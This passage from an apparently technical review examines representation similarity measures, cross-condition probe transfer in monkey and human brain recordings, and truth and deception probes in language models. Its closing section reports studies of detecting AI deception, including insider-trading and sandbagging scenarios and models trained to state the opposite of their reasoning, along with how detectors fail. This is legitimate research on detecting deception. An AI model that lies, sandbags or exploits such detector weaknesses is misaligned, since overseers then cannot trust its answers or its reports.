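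The same effect appeared in networks that had learned their own representations. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reconstruct 180 rotated versions of a handwritten Japanese character. The units in each network responded most strongly to different rotation angles, spaced roughly evenly, but the starting point of the sequence varied from network to network. Among networks with 15 active units, the starting point had almost no correlation with reconstruction error (0.03). However, the difference between two networks' starting points had a correlation of −0.91 with the CKA between them.

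The effect shrinks as more units cover the same range of angles, if each unit responds to an equally wide range. But training sometimes silenced most units or gave many of them the same preferred direction, so a network with 15 units behaved as if it had only four. The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all angles alike. A real difference between two matrices may therefore have no effect on what the networks can do.

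### Correcting for the similarity of the inputs

One response to misleadingly high scores is to remove the similarity that comes from the inputs themselves. Two images with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in the early layers of almost any network, even a random one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, subtract this contribution before comparing networks. If K is a network's similarity matrix and K⁰ is the similarity matrix of the raw inputs, the corrected matrix is

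K − αK⁰,

where α is the value that makes the remaining entries as small as possible in total squared size.

Ordinary CKA gave a similarity of 0.99 between the first layers of two ResNet-18 networks with heavily randomised weights, and 0.95 between those of a pretrained ResNet-18 and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. The second pair should be more similar. After correction, the scores were 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the related pair.

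The correction was less successful in deeper layers. In another test, Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified all 50 trained pairs. Ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers randomised the comparison networks. From the fifth block onwards, neither version identified more than 4%. The correction assumes that input similarity simply adds to the similarity of representations, and Cui and colleagues suggest that this may not be true in deeper layers.

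This correction accounts for overall similarity between inputs, so it may miss a spurious feature that is a small part of the input but has a large effect on the representation. For example, it would probably do little about the telltale pixel, because one pixel hardly affects the distance between two whole images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also note that the correction cannot generally remove the effect of symmetries.

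### Testing similarity measures against behaviour

Another response is to test the measures themselves, as Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) do in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They argue that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a representation can do, and only to those. They tested CKA, orthogonal Procrustes distance and PWCCA on the language model BERT. PWCCA finds the directions along which two representations are most strongly correlated.

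To test sensitivity, they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those with the least variance. They counted a change as detectable when it produced a larger distance than retraining the network from a different random starting point. To measure how much useful information each deletion removed, they used a probe for the sentiment of film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

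| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA was the most sensitive to lost information but distinguished layers poorly. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks with different random initializations than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA distinguished layers well but missed large losses of information. Procrustes was the best compromise, and it also performed consistently well when Ding and colleagues correlated the measures with differences in probe accuracy. In one set of tests, on accuracy with unfamiliar kinds of data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

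Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the squared distance that remains. After the usual rescaling, this distance runs from 0 to 2. It is more sensitive than CKA, and the earlier example helps to explain why. If an easy feature has ten times the variance of a hard one, the squared Procrustes distance between a network that encodes both and one that encodes only the easy feature is 0.09, while the CKA distance (1 − CKA) is only 0.005. CKA squares the variances, so a feature with a tenth of the variance has a hundredth of the weight. Procrustes distance also gives the hard feature less weight, but the imbalance is smaller.

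### A benchmark with artificial shortcuts

A more direct test is whether a measure can distinguish networks that use different features. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test in its benchmark of 24 similarity measures, among them RSA, CKA and Procrustes. The benchmark covers 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs.

For this test, the researchers added an artificial shortcut to the training data, a feature that could reveal the correct label. For one group of five networks, the shortcut always matched the label. For another group it was random, and for further groups it matched a fixed percentage of the time. They then recorded every network's representations of the same test inputs, with random shortcuts added. A measure does well if it gives higher similarity to two networks from the same group than to two from different groups.

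In this design, the shortcuts in the test inputs must be random with respect to class. If the shortcut always matched the class, a network that used the shortcut and one that used the class could both separate the inputs into the same clusters.

Even so, networks in the same group may encode a hard feature in different ways, as in the XOR example, which would lower the similarity within their group. A measure could therefore score poorly even if it can detect the shortcut, because it is also sensitive to differences in encoding. A good score would show that the measure can distinguish the groups, but not which feature each network uses.

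The benchmark also compares networks trained with different amounts of augmentation, the practice of altering training images or text to make a network less sensitive to such changes. Klabunde and colleagues recorded these networks' representations on unaltered test data, so this comparison detects differences in invariance only indirectly. Networks can look alike on unaltered data and still differ in which changes they ignore, as Nanda and colleagues' networks did.

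### RSA when class and background vary independently

RSA is more informative about invariance when the test images combine every class equally often with every value of the spurious feature, such as the background. Researchers can then compare a network's dissimilarity matrix with one hypothesis matrix for the class and another for the background.

Without this balance, the two hypotheses are hard to separate. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of pictures. Over many pairs of pictures, the class-only and background-only matrices have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81. A network that encoded only the background would therefore score 0.81 on the class hypothesis. If the background matches the bird in half of the pictures, the correlation between the two matrices falls to zero.

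With balanced pictures, a higher score for the class than for the background shows that the class influences the distances more, but not that the network has removed the background. For example, with the representation (y, 0.1s), squared distances correlate at only 0.01 with the background hypothesis, but a probe can still decode the background perfectly if there is little noise.

The class and background hypothesis matrices can also miss a feature that a representation encodes only in combination with another. The representation y × s from the first section determines the background within each class, but its distances don't correlate with either matrix. They would perfectly match a third hypothesis matrix that has 0 for two pictures with the same value of y × s and 1 otherwise.

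Comparing the matrices for land and water pictures separately does not test transfer either. In the earlier example (y, 3ys), where a class probe does not transfer, waterbirds and landbirds are 6.32 apart on both backgrounds, so the two matrices are identical. The distances between land and water pictures show the failure to transfer, because a waterbird on land is 6 away from waterbirds on water but only 2 away from landbirds on water.

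## Training a probe under one condition and testing it under another

Researchers usually test a probe on new inputs from the same mixture of conditions that they trained it on. The training data for the balanced Waterbirds probes, for example, included both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. High accuracy in such a test shows that one boundary can separate the classes on both backgrounds, but not that a boundary fitted only to images with water backgrounds would transfer to images with land backgrounds.

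*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) developed a test of transfer for recordings from monkeys' brains and also applied it to simulated networks. The test trains a linear classifier on data from some conditions and measures its accuracy in others, which the paper calls cross-condition generalisation performance. Similar tests already existed, but researchers had mostly applied them to one variable at a time.

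### A class direction that reverses

As an example of what ordinary probing can miss, suppose a network represents each picture by three numbers, (2ys, 3s, 0.5y), where the bird y and the background s are each +1 or −1 as before.

| Group | Representation |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (2, 3, 0.5) |
| Landbird on water | (−2, 3, −0.5) |
| Waterbird on land | (−2, −3, 0.5) |
| Landbird on land | (2, −3, −0.5) |

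One simple probe uses the difference between the two class means as its weights and puts the boundary halfway between the means. If the four groups are equally large, the class means are (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, −0.5). The probe therefore uses only the third number and classifies every bird correctly.

If we fit the same kind of probe only to birds on water, the difference between the class means is (4, 0, 1). The probe's score is then four times the first number plus the third. On water, waterbirds score 8.5 and landbirds score −8.5. On land, waterbirds score −7.5 and landbirds score 7.5, so the probe misclassifies all of them.

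Even with realistic noise, an ordinary probe's accuracy would not reveal the problem. If the noise in each number had a standard deviation of 0.25, the probe fitted to both backgrounds would still be 97.7% accurate on new pictures, but the one fitted only to birds on water would still misclassify almost every bird on land.

Now suppose the first number is 2y instead of 2ys, so the representation is (2y, 3s, 0.5y). The difference between the class means is (4, 0, 1) on both backgrounds, so a probe fitted on water works perfectly on land. An ordinary probe cannot distinguish the two representations, because it decodes the bird and the background perfectly from both.

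In the first representation, the third number has the same meaning on both backgrounds, so they share a class direction even though the probe failed. A probe fitted to birds on water relies mostly on the larger first number, as in the earlier example (y, 3ys). A failed test shows that the boundary the probe learned does not transfer, but another fitting method might find one that does.

### Two monkeys and a hidden context

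Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys on a task with four familiar images. After each image, the monkey had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink, and correct responses to the other two only avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial.

The task had two contexts. When the context changed, the correct action reversed for all four images and the reward changed for two of them. The context changed every 50 to 70 trials without a signal, so the monkeys had to infer it from the results of their actions. After seeing that the rule had changed for one image, they responded correctly to the other images more often than chance.

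The four images in two contexts give eight conditions, one for each combination of context, reward and action. In the terms used for Waterbirds, context can be treated as the class, and reward and action as the other features, which vary within each class.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They recorded only a few neurons at a time, so they built a complete activity vector for each condition by combining each neuron's response from a randomly chosen trial of that condition. This procedure discards most correlations between neurons' trial-to-trial noise.

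### Holding out conditions

To calculate the score for context, Bernardi and colleagues used the following steps:

1. Divide the eight conditions by context, with four on each side.
2. Set aside one condition from each side.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict context from activity in the other six conditions.
4. Test it on the two conditions that it has not seen.
5. Repeat this for all 16 choices of held-out conditions and average the accuracies.

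For ordinary decoding, they instead trained and tested the classifier on different trials from all eight conditions.

The analysis covered all 35 ways to divide the eight conditions into two groups of four, including the divisions by context, reward and action. Most of the others have no natural name, but including them shows whether the variables that matter in the task differ from arbitrary ones.

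### The parallelism score

The companion measure, the parallelism score, asks directly whether the class direction is the same in each condition. It needs only the mean activity f in each condition. The researchers match each condition a on one side of a division with a condition b on the other, then calculate a direction of length 1 for each pair:

v = (f(a) − f(b)) / ‖f(a) − f(b)‖.

With eight conditions, this gives four directions. For each of the 24 ways of matching the conditions, the mean cosine of the angles between the directions is calculated. The parallelism score is the highest of these means.

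For the representation (2ys, 3s, 0.5y), matching birds on the same background gives the directions (4, 0, 1) and (−4, 0, 1), whose cosine is −15/17, or about −0.88. The only other matching gives −0.95. The parallelism score is the larger of the two, −0.88. For the representation (2y, 3s, 0.5y), the score is 1.

A high parallelism score usually predicts good transfer, but Bernardi and colleagues point out exceptions. The noise may have an awkward shape, for instance, or the four conditions may form a slanted parallelogram instead of a rectangle. In the representation (y + 3s, 3s), a waterbird's first number is 2 higher than a landbird's on either background, so the parallelism score is 1. A probe fitted to birds on water has its boundary at 3, between waterbirds at 4 and landbirds at 2. On land, waterbirds are at −2 and landbirds at −4, so the probe classifies them all as landbirds and is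 right only half the time.

### Choosing a null model

A score above 50% could arise by luck, since a boundary fitted to six conditions might happen to suit the other two. Bernardi and colleagues considered two null models:

- **Shuffled data.** For each neuron separately, they assigned the trials to random conditions. This removes almost all information about the conditions, so nothing remains to decode.
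- **Random geometry.** They moved the mean of each condition to a random position while keeping the total spread of the means the same. They also kept much of the structure of the noise around each mean.

In a random geometry, a linear classifier can usually still decode the variables, but there is no systematic reason for a boundary trained under one condition to transfer to another. A random geometry is therefore a suitable baseline for the cross-condition score, and the researchers used it as one. For ordinary decoding and the parallelism score, they used shuffled data. For each measure, they chose the baseline that gave the wider range of chance results.

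### Decodable but not transferable

Just before the monkeys' brains could respond to a new image, most of the 35 variables were decodable from all three areas, but few transferred. The previous trial's context and reward transferred in all three areas. The previous action was decodable from the hippocampus but transferred only in the two prefrontal areas.

The two scores differed most clearly after the image appeared, when ordinary decoding of context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was about 90% accurate but the cross-condition score was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared, ordinary decoding was also about 90% accurate, but the cross-condition score was about 80%. Ordinary decoding accuracy was therefore almost the same for two very different arrangements of neural activity.

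A cluster-based measure would have missed the transfer in some areas. Bernardi and colleagues compared the average distance between contexts with the average distance within them. By this measure, only the hippocampus seemed to represent context in a transferable form before the image appeared. As in the earlier examples with silhouette scores, large differences due to other variables can hide a consistent class direction.

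The researchers also compared the monkeys' correct trials with their error trials. The table gives the fall in accuracy for context on error trials, in percentage points, with one standard deviation.

| Area | Cross-condition score | Ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 6.9 ± 10.8 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 6.9 ± 3.0 | 6.3 ± 9.0 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 6.5 ± 3.1 | 5.3 ± 9.8 |

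Only the falls in the cross-condition score were statistically significant, which suggests that the arrangement of the conditions is related to the monkeys' performance. But ordinary decoding fell by almost as much in the two prefrontal areas, and its estimates were about three times as uncertain. These data therefore do not establish that errors affected the cross-condition score more than ordinary decoding.

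### Networks that learn several tasks

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. In the network's last hidden layer, linear classifiers decoded all 35 divisions of the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only the two divisions that the network had learned transferred significantly better than in a random geometry, and an ordinary probe would not have identified those two.

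Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how many tasks a network needs to learn before its representation transfers in this way. Their inputs depended on five underlying variables, like the colour and shape of a berry. A separate network first scrambled these variables into a representation with nearly 200 effective dimensions. Classifiers could learn from this representation but transferred poorly.

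A second network then learned up to 15 yes-or-no tasks, each of which divided the space of the five variables with a randomly placed flat boundary. Johnston and Fusi trained a classifier for a new division using one half of the space and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy exceeded 90% once the network had learned eight tasks. In a stricter test, they trained a linear regression on one half to predict the value of a variable in the other half. It explained over 80% of the variance once the network had learned nine tasks.

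Their explanation concerns the dimensions of the correct answers. For an input x, a simplified version of the loss is

L = ½ ‖sign(Ax) − W r(x)‖²,

where r(x) is the representation, W is the output layer's weights and A contains one row for each task. With P tasks and D variables, the correct answers sign(Ax) vary mainly along min(P, D) directions. Ten tasks on five variables therefore need only about five strong directions, and a representation in which each variable has a consistent direction can serve all ten. With one or two tasks, the network can discard most of the other information.

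The new divisions in this test differed from the tasks the network had learned, so a low score for a network trained on one task does not mean that a probe for that task would fail to transfer. This matters for classifiers that learn only one division, such as those trained on Waterbirds.

Transfer also depends on the kind of task. Johnston and Fusi created grid tasks by dividing the space into a grid and randomly assigning each cell to one of two categories. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not learn representations that transferred well, because the answers to different tasks had little in common. However, networks trained on 15 ordinary tasks and more than 45 grid tasks still transferred well.

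The main result held for networks trained by reinforcement learning and for images of chairs and simple shapes. For the images, Johnston and Fusi started with a network trained on ImageNet. Its representations transferred well only after further training on several tasks that depended on position and on size or rotation.

### Transfer without removal

In the monkeys' brains, a probe for context transferred across different rewards and actions even though both reward and action remained decodable, so transfer did not depend on removing information about them. An earlier abstract by the same researchers, in the proceedings of the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), explains that removing such information would be a poor general solution, because neurons that discarded everything about the individual examples could represent only one abstract variable.

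To measure how much else was decodable, Bernardi and colleagues averaged the accuracy of ordinary decoding over all 35 variables, a measure they call the shattering dimensionality. The shattering dimensionality would be close to chance if the conditions formed two tight clusters, one for each context. It was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas before the image appeared, and 0.88 or 0.89 afterwards. These values were higher than those for a box with the conditions at its corners and its sides adjusted to match the transfer measured for context, reward and action. The real arrangement was therefore a box regular enough for some variables to transfer, but distorted in a way that made many others decodable.

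Research on vision also supports this conclusion. In a study published in 2016, neuroscientists recorded neural activity in monkeys viewing 5,760 images of 64 objects in eight categories. The objects varied in position, size and pose, and the backgrounds were unrelated to the categories. The inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, encoded position, size and pose more explicitly than earlier visual areas did. Information about these properties therefore increased along the same pathway that builds up information about category.

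Studies of people have found information about position in late visual areas, but their results differ on whether it increases along the visual pathway. Graumann, Ciuffi and colleagues (2022), in *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain*, found that representations of an object's location emerged gradually along the pathway when the background was cluttered. Deep networks showed a similar progression across their layers. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* reports that an object's position could be predicted from brain scans about as accurately using late areas as early ones. Individual neurons in late areas respond to larger regions of the visual field, but the combined activity of many neurons can still indicate an object's position precisely if those regions overlap.

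The visual studies are less direct evidence of transfer than the recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. The visual studies show that a brain area can make an object recognisable while retaining information about its position. To show transfer, researchers would also have to train a category classifier on objects in some positions and test it on objects in others.

### Which conditions to hold out

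The result of a transfer test can depend heavily on which conditions are held out. In the representation (2y, 3s, 0.5y), a probe trained on birds over water works perfectly over land. But if we train it on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the difference between the class means is (4, 6, 1), so the probe gives more weight to the background than to the bird. When we test it on the other two groups, a waterbird on land scores 8 − 18 + 0.5 = −9.5, and the probe gets every picture wrong.

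There are four ways to choose one training group from each class. In this example, two of them give 100% and two give 0%, so the average would be 50%, even though the class direction is identical on both backgrounds. The splits that give 0% test whether a probe still works when bird and background are perfectly correlated in its training data, which is harder than transfer from one background to another. More conditions make the test less sensitive to this problem. With eight conditions at the corners of a cube and six of them used for training, every choice gives perfect transfer for the variables that define the cube's faces.

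Another limit, which Bernardi and colleagues note, is that the monkeys had practised all eight conditions many times, including those held out from the classifier's training. They assume that transfer between familiar conditions is a good guide to behaviour in unfamiliar ones, but their experiment did not test this.

Passing the test for one spurious feature also doesn't show that a representation would pass it for another. Let t be +1 for pictures taken by day and −1 for pictures taken at night, and suppose the representation is (2yt, 3s, 0.5y). If half of the pictures on each background were taken at night, a probe trained on birds over water relies on the third number and works perfectly over land. But a probe trained on daytime pictures gets every bird wrong at night, which a researcher who tested only the background would not discover.

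### Recent recordings from monkeys and people

Transfer can develop with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned a task in which pairs of colours indicated the context. The researchers trained a classifier to decode context from one set of stimuli and tested it on another set with different colours. The classifier transferred reliably by the end of learning. Individual neurons' preferences also became more consistent between the two sets. The correlation in how strongly neurons distinguished the contexts rose from −0.15 (not significant) to 0.37.

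*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the direction appears to reverse. The researchers recorded 726 neurons in 21 people with epilepsy as they played a computer game, using a joystick to chase one of up to two fleeing squares, the "prey". They trained a classifier to predict from neural activity whether the player's marker was on the left or right of the screen, then used it to predict which side each prey was on. They also trained classifiers on the chosen prey's position and on the player's gaze direction, which they measured in only a few players.

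| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Chosen prey | 73% |
| Player | Unchosen prey | 32% |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 26% |
| Gaze | Player | 79% |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 62% |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 44% (not significant) |

An accuracy of 32% on a choice between two options still indicates that the classifier found information, because reversing every prediction would make it 68% accurate. Chericoni and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus represents the unchosen prey along a reversed axis. The score for a single pair of conditions can reveal such a reversal, but averaging over several pairs might hide it.

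Another explanation is possible because the conditions came from the same stretches of neural activity, sorted by the position of the player, each prey or the player's gaze, rather than from separate trials. Players chased the chosen prey, so the two were probably often on the same side of the screen. If the unchosen prey tended to be on the other side, neurons that encoded only the player's position could produce both the transfer and the reversal. Chericoni and colleagues compared their scores with those for randomly shuffled left and right labels, but this comparison does not rule out that explanation. A stricter test would use only moments when the player's side of the screen did not predict the prey's.

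## Truth and deception probes in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token. Researchers train probes on these vectors to predict whether a statement is true or whether an answer is deceptive. These probes face the same problem as classifiers trained on Waterbirds, because true and false statements in a training set may also differ in spurious features such as topic, wording, format and length.

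Researchers usually test these probes with a version of the cross-condition test, training on one dataset and testing on another. But two text datasets usually differ in many ways, so both success and failure are harder to interpret than in experiments where monkeys saw eight planned conditions.

### Simple statements about cities, words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used templates to write short, uncontroversial statements that placed a city in a country, translated a Spanish word or compared two numbers. Other datasets negated these statements with "not" or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

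Within each dataset, the template kept format and wording almost constant. To remove subtler clues, Marks and Tegmark drew each false country with a probability equal to its frequency among the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. In the "and" statements, each of the two claims was true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), independently of the other, so the whole statement was true half of the time.

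Text probability was harder to control. A language model predicts the next token, so it might represent how probable a statement's text is instead of whether the statement is true. The table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it.

| Dataset | Correlation between truth and probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Cities with "not" | −0.63 |
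| Spanish words | 0.95 |
| Spanish words with "not" | −0.89 |

The sign reverses because the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Negated statements can therefore distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for likely text.

### What the plots showed about negation

For each dataset, Marks and Tegmark plotted the representations along their first two principal components. In the two larger models, true and false statements separated clearly in the simple datasets. Principal component analysis uses no labels, so truth, or something correlated with it, must have been one of the largest sources of variation. This is partly because the simple datasets were built from templates that left little else to vary. In the smallest model, number comparisons instead clustered by surface features,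 such as whether they contained "eighty".

The direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they were the same. For statements about cities and their negations, the directions in the 13-billion-parameter model were opposite in the early layers, perpendicular in later layers, and similar in the layers after that.

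Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model encodes two features, truth and something like close association. Suppose the representation is (t, ka), where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and a is +1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. Without "not", a equals t, so true and false statements differ along (1, k). With "not", a equals −t, so they differ along (1, −k). The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

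(1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

If association is three times as large as truth, the cosine is −0.8 and the directions are almost opposite. The cosine is 0 if association and truth are equally large, and 0.8 if association is a third as large as truth. We would expect the rotation across layers if association shrank relative to truth.

In this example, taking the difference between class means on statements without "not" gives a probe with weights proportional to (1, k). The probe gives a true negated statement a score of 1 − k², which is negative whenever association is larger than truth. If the training data contain equal numbers of statements with and without "not", the association cancels out of the class means and the probe uses only truth.

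Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved their probes' average accuracy on other datasets, mainly by raising accuracy on negated statements about Spanish translations. More surprisingly, in the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, which differ from the comparisons in both topic and template.

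Probability alone does not explain this transfer. Marks and Tegmark trained separate probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes worked on some datasets in which true statements were also likely, but did worse than chance on others, especially where true statements were unlikely. All the statements were uncontroversial, however, so the truth probes could be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true.

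Probes that transferred about equally well also differed in how much their directions affected the model's answers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a logistic regression probe and a difference-in-class-means probe, both trained on cities, classified Spanish statements about equally well. When the researchers added each probe's direction to the representations of false statements, the logistic regression direction moved the model's true-or-false answer 13% of the way to its usual answer for true statements, while the difference-in-means direction moved it 77% of the way. Emneby and colleagues' birth-year probes showed a similar gap between how well a probe predicted and how much its direction influenced the model.

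### Probes that failed on "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested a method that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced earlier that year and got much worse results. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30b, using statements about animals, companies, inventions and other topics, almost none of them negated. At one late layer, the best of ten probes was 82.1% accurate on scientific facts, a topic that was not in its training data. Accuracy on negated scientific facts was 37.3%.

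The probe had evidently found a signal that pointed the wrong way on negated statements, as association would in the example above. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 56.8%.

Negated examples helped Marks and Tegmark's probes far more than Levinstein and Herrmann's. The two studies used different models, layers, statements and kinds of probe, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered. Marks and Tegmark took representations from the middle layers at the punctuation mark that ends a statement, while Levinstein and Herrmann took theirs from late layers at the last word.

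Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a problem that adding more negations would not solve. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence. In such data, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify" and many other properties, so a probe for any of them would score as well as a probe for truth. These properties no longer coincide on disputed or unfamiliar statements, where a truth probe would be most useful and researchers have no reliable labels.

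Changing who wrote the statements can also affect a probe's accuracy. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe on statements that a language model generated from trivia questions. The probe's accuracy was poor even though its training statements came from the same source, and adjusting its threshold did not help much.

### Searching for truth without labels

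In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that avoids labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs of texts, x⁺ and x⁻, that give opposite answers to the same question, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Training adjusts a probe p, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement.

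Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* by showing that, for any such property h, the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss. Which property a real probe finds must therefore depend on something other than the loss.

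Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS probes on film reviews using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each text contained a review and a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the review pairs and "Shed" to the other half. They trained the probes from 50 random starting points and also tried k-means and principal component analysis.

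Without the extra words, all three methods predicted the reviews' sentiment well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). The methods based on k-means and principal components instead distinguished reviews with "Banana" from those with "Shed" with high accuracy, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained with labels still predicted sentiment well, so the representation still encoded sentiment, but the random word had become the more prominent feature.

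A less artificial feature had the same effect. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied by her earlier answers, which were wrong whenever the question concerned companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes in the first experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text, rather than represent an opinion.

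Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes were between 50% and 57% accurate at distinguishing true statements from false ones. In one layer, the probes instead separated statements by whether they contained "not". Their average output was 0.990 for statements without the word and 0.012 for statements with it, although about half of each kind were true.

### Feature strength

If classifiers usually learn the most prominent feature, a researcher could try to measure prominence in advance. Feature strength is a score for each feature that predicts which of two correlated features a classifier will learn.

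Suppose we want to compare truth with language. We train a classifier on true statements in Spanish and false statements in English, so that either feature predicts the label perfectly. We then test it on false statements in Spanish and true ones in English. If it puts the false Spanish statements with the true Spanish ones, it has learned the language. After many such contests between different features, we look for one number S per feature such that

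preference for A over B ≈ S_A − S_B.

The scores work like chess ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. Twenty features form 190 pairs but need only 20 scores, so we can test the scores by fitting them to some of the pairs and predicting the winners of the rest.

The earlier bird example shows how a probe based on the difference between class means produces its scores. Suppose the representation is (y, 3s), and the bird y and the background s always match in training. The class means are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the probe's weights are proportional to (1, 3). A waterbird on land, at (1, −3), scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe classifies it by its background. The strengths are 1 for the bird and 9 for the background, which are the squares of the features' sizes. The same rule holds for any two features whose directions are at right angles.

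Other classifiers give features different strengths. In logistic regression, for instance, a feature's strength also depends on noise, and retraining the whole language model can change the representation. Strength therefore depends on the feature, the model and the training method.

Feature strength matters most when two features fit the training data equally well. Mueller and colleagues point out that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough in principle. If deception is weaker than a feature that accompanies it, such as a long instruction to play a role, a deception probe may detect that feature instead.

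### Training on one kind of deception and testing on others

Research on deception probes usually looks at answers a model gives in a particular situation, not only at single statements. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trains one probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone, and another on identical true statements that follow an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The paper's datasets of longer scenarios, which include insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging), have become standard tests of transfer.

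Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used four of these datasets to study why transfer fails. They trained probes on the role-play scenarios and tested them on the other three, using one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each probe's ranking of the answers by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The role-play probe scored 0.874 on one of the two insider trading datasets, 0.706 on the other and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested whether the representation lacked the necessary information by keeping only the 100 largest principal components of the role-play data and training new probes on each test dataset. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950 on held-out answers, so the information was present, but the role-play probe had weighted other directions.

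They then searched for a smaller set of components that would transfer. At each step, they added the component that most improved the score on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and they tested the result on examples the search had not used.

Such a search requires labels for the new situation, so Yoo and Skapars tried a second method that used only the role-play data. For each component, they gave a language model the eight answers with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated how well that contrast would generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs.

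| Components used by the role-play probe | Insider trading, harder dataset | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation, no selection | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Selected with labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Selected from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

Selecting components by their descriptions recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Choosing the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on insider trading, so the improvement did not come from having fewer components. Choosing those with the largest weights in the role-play probe was no better than using the full representation, evidently because those components were tied to the role-play scenarios. All these results come from one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the selected components affect the model's answers.

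How a model comes to lie can matter as much to lie detection as the situation in which it lies. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When the prompt induced the lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes scored much lower on 13 models that had learned in training to state the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. A prompt that induces lying is a feature that accompanies the lie, and these models lied without such a prompt.

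### Perfect transfer with a shared template

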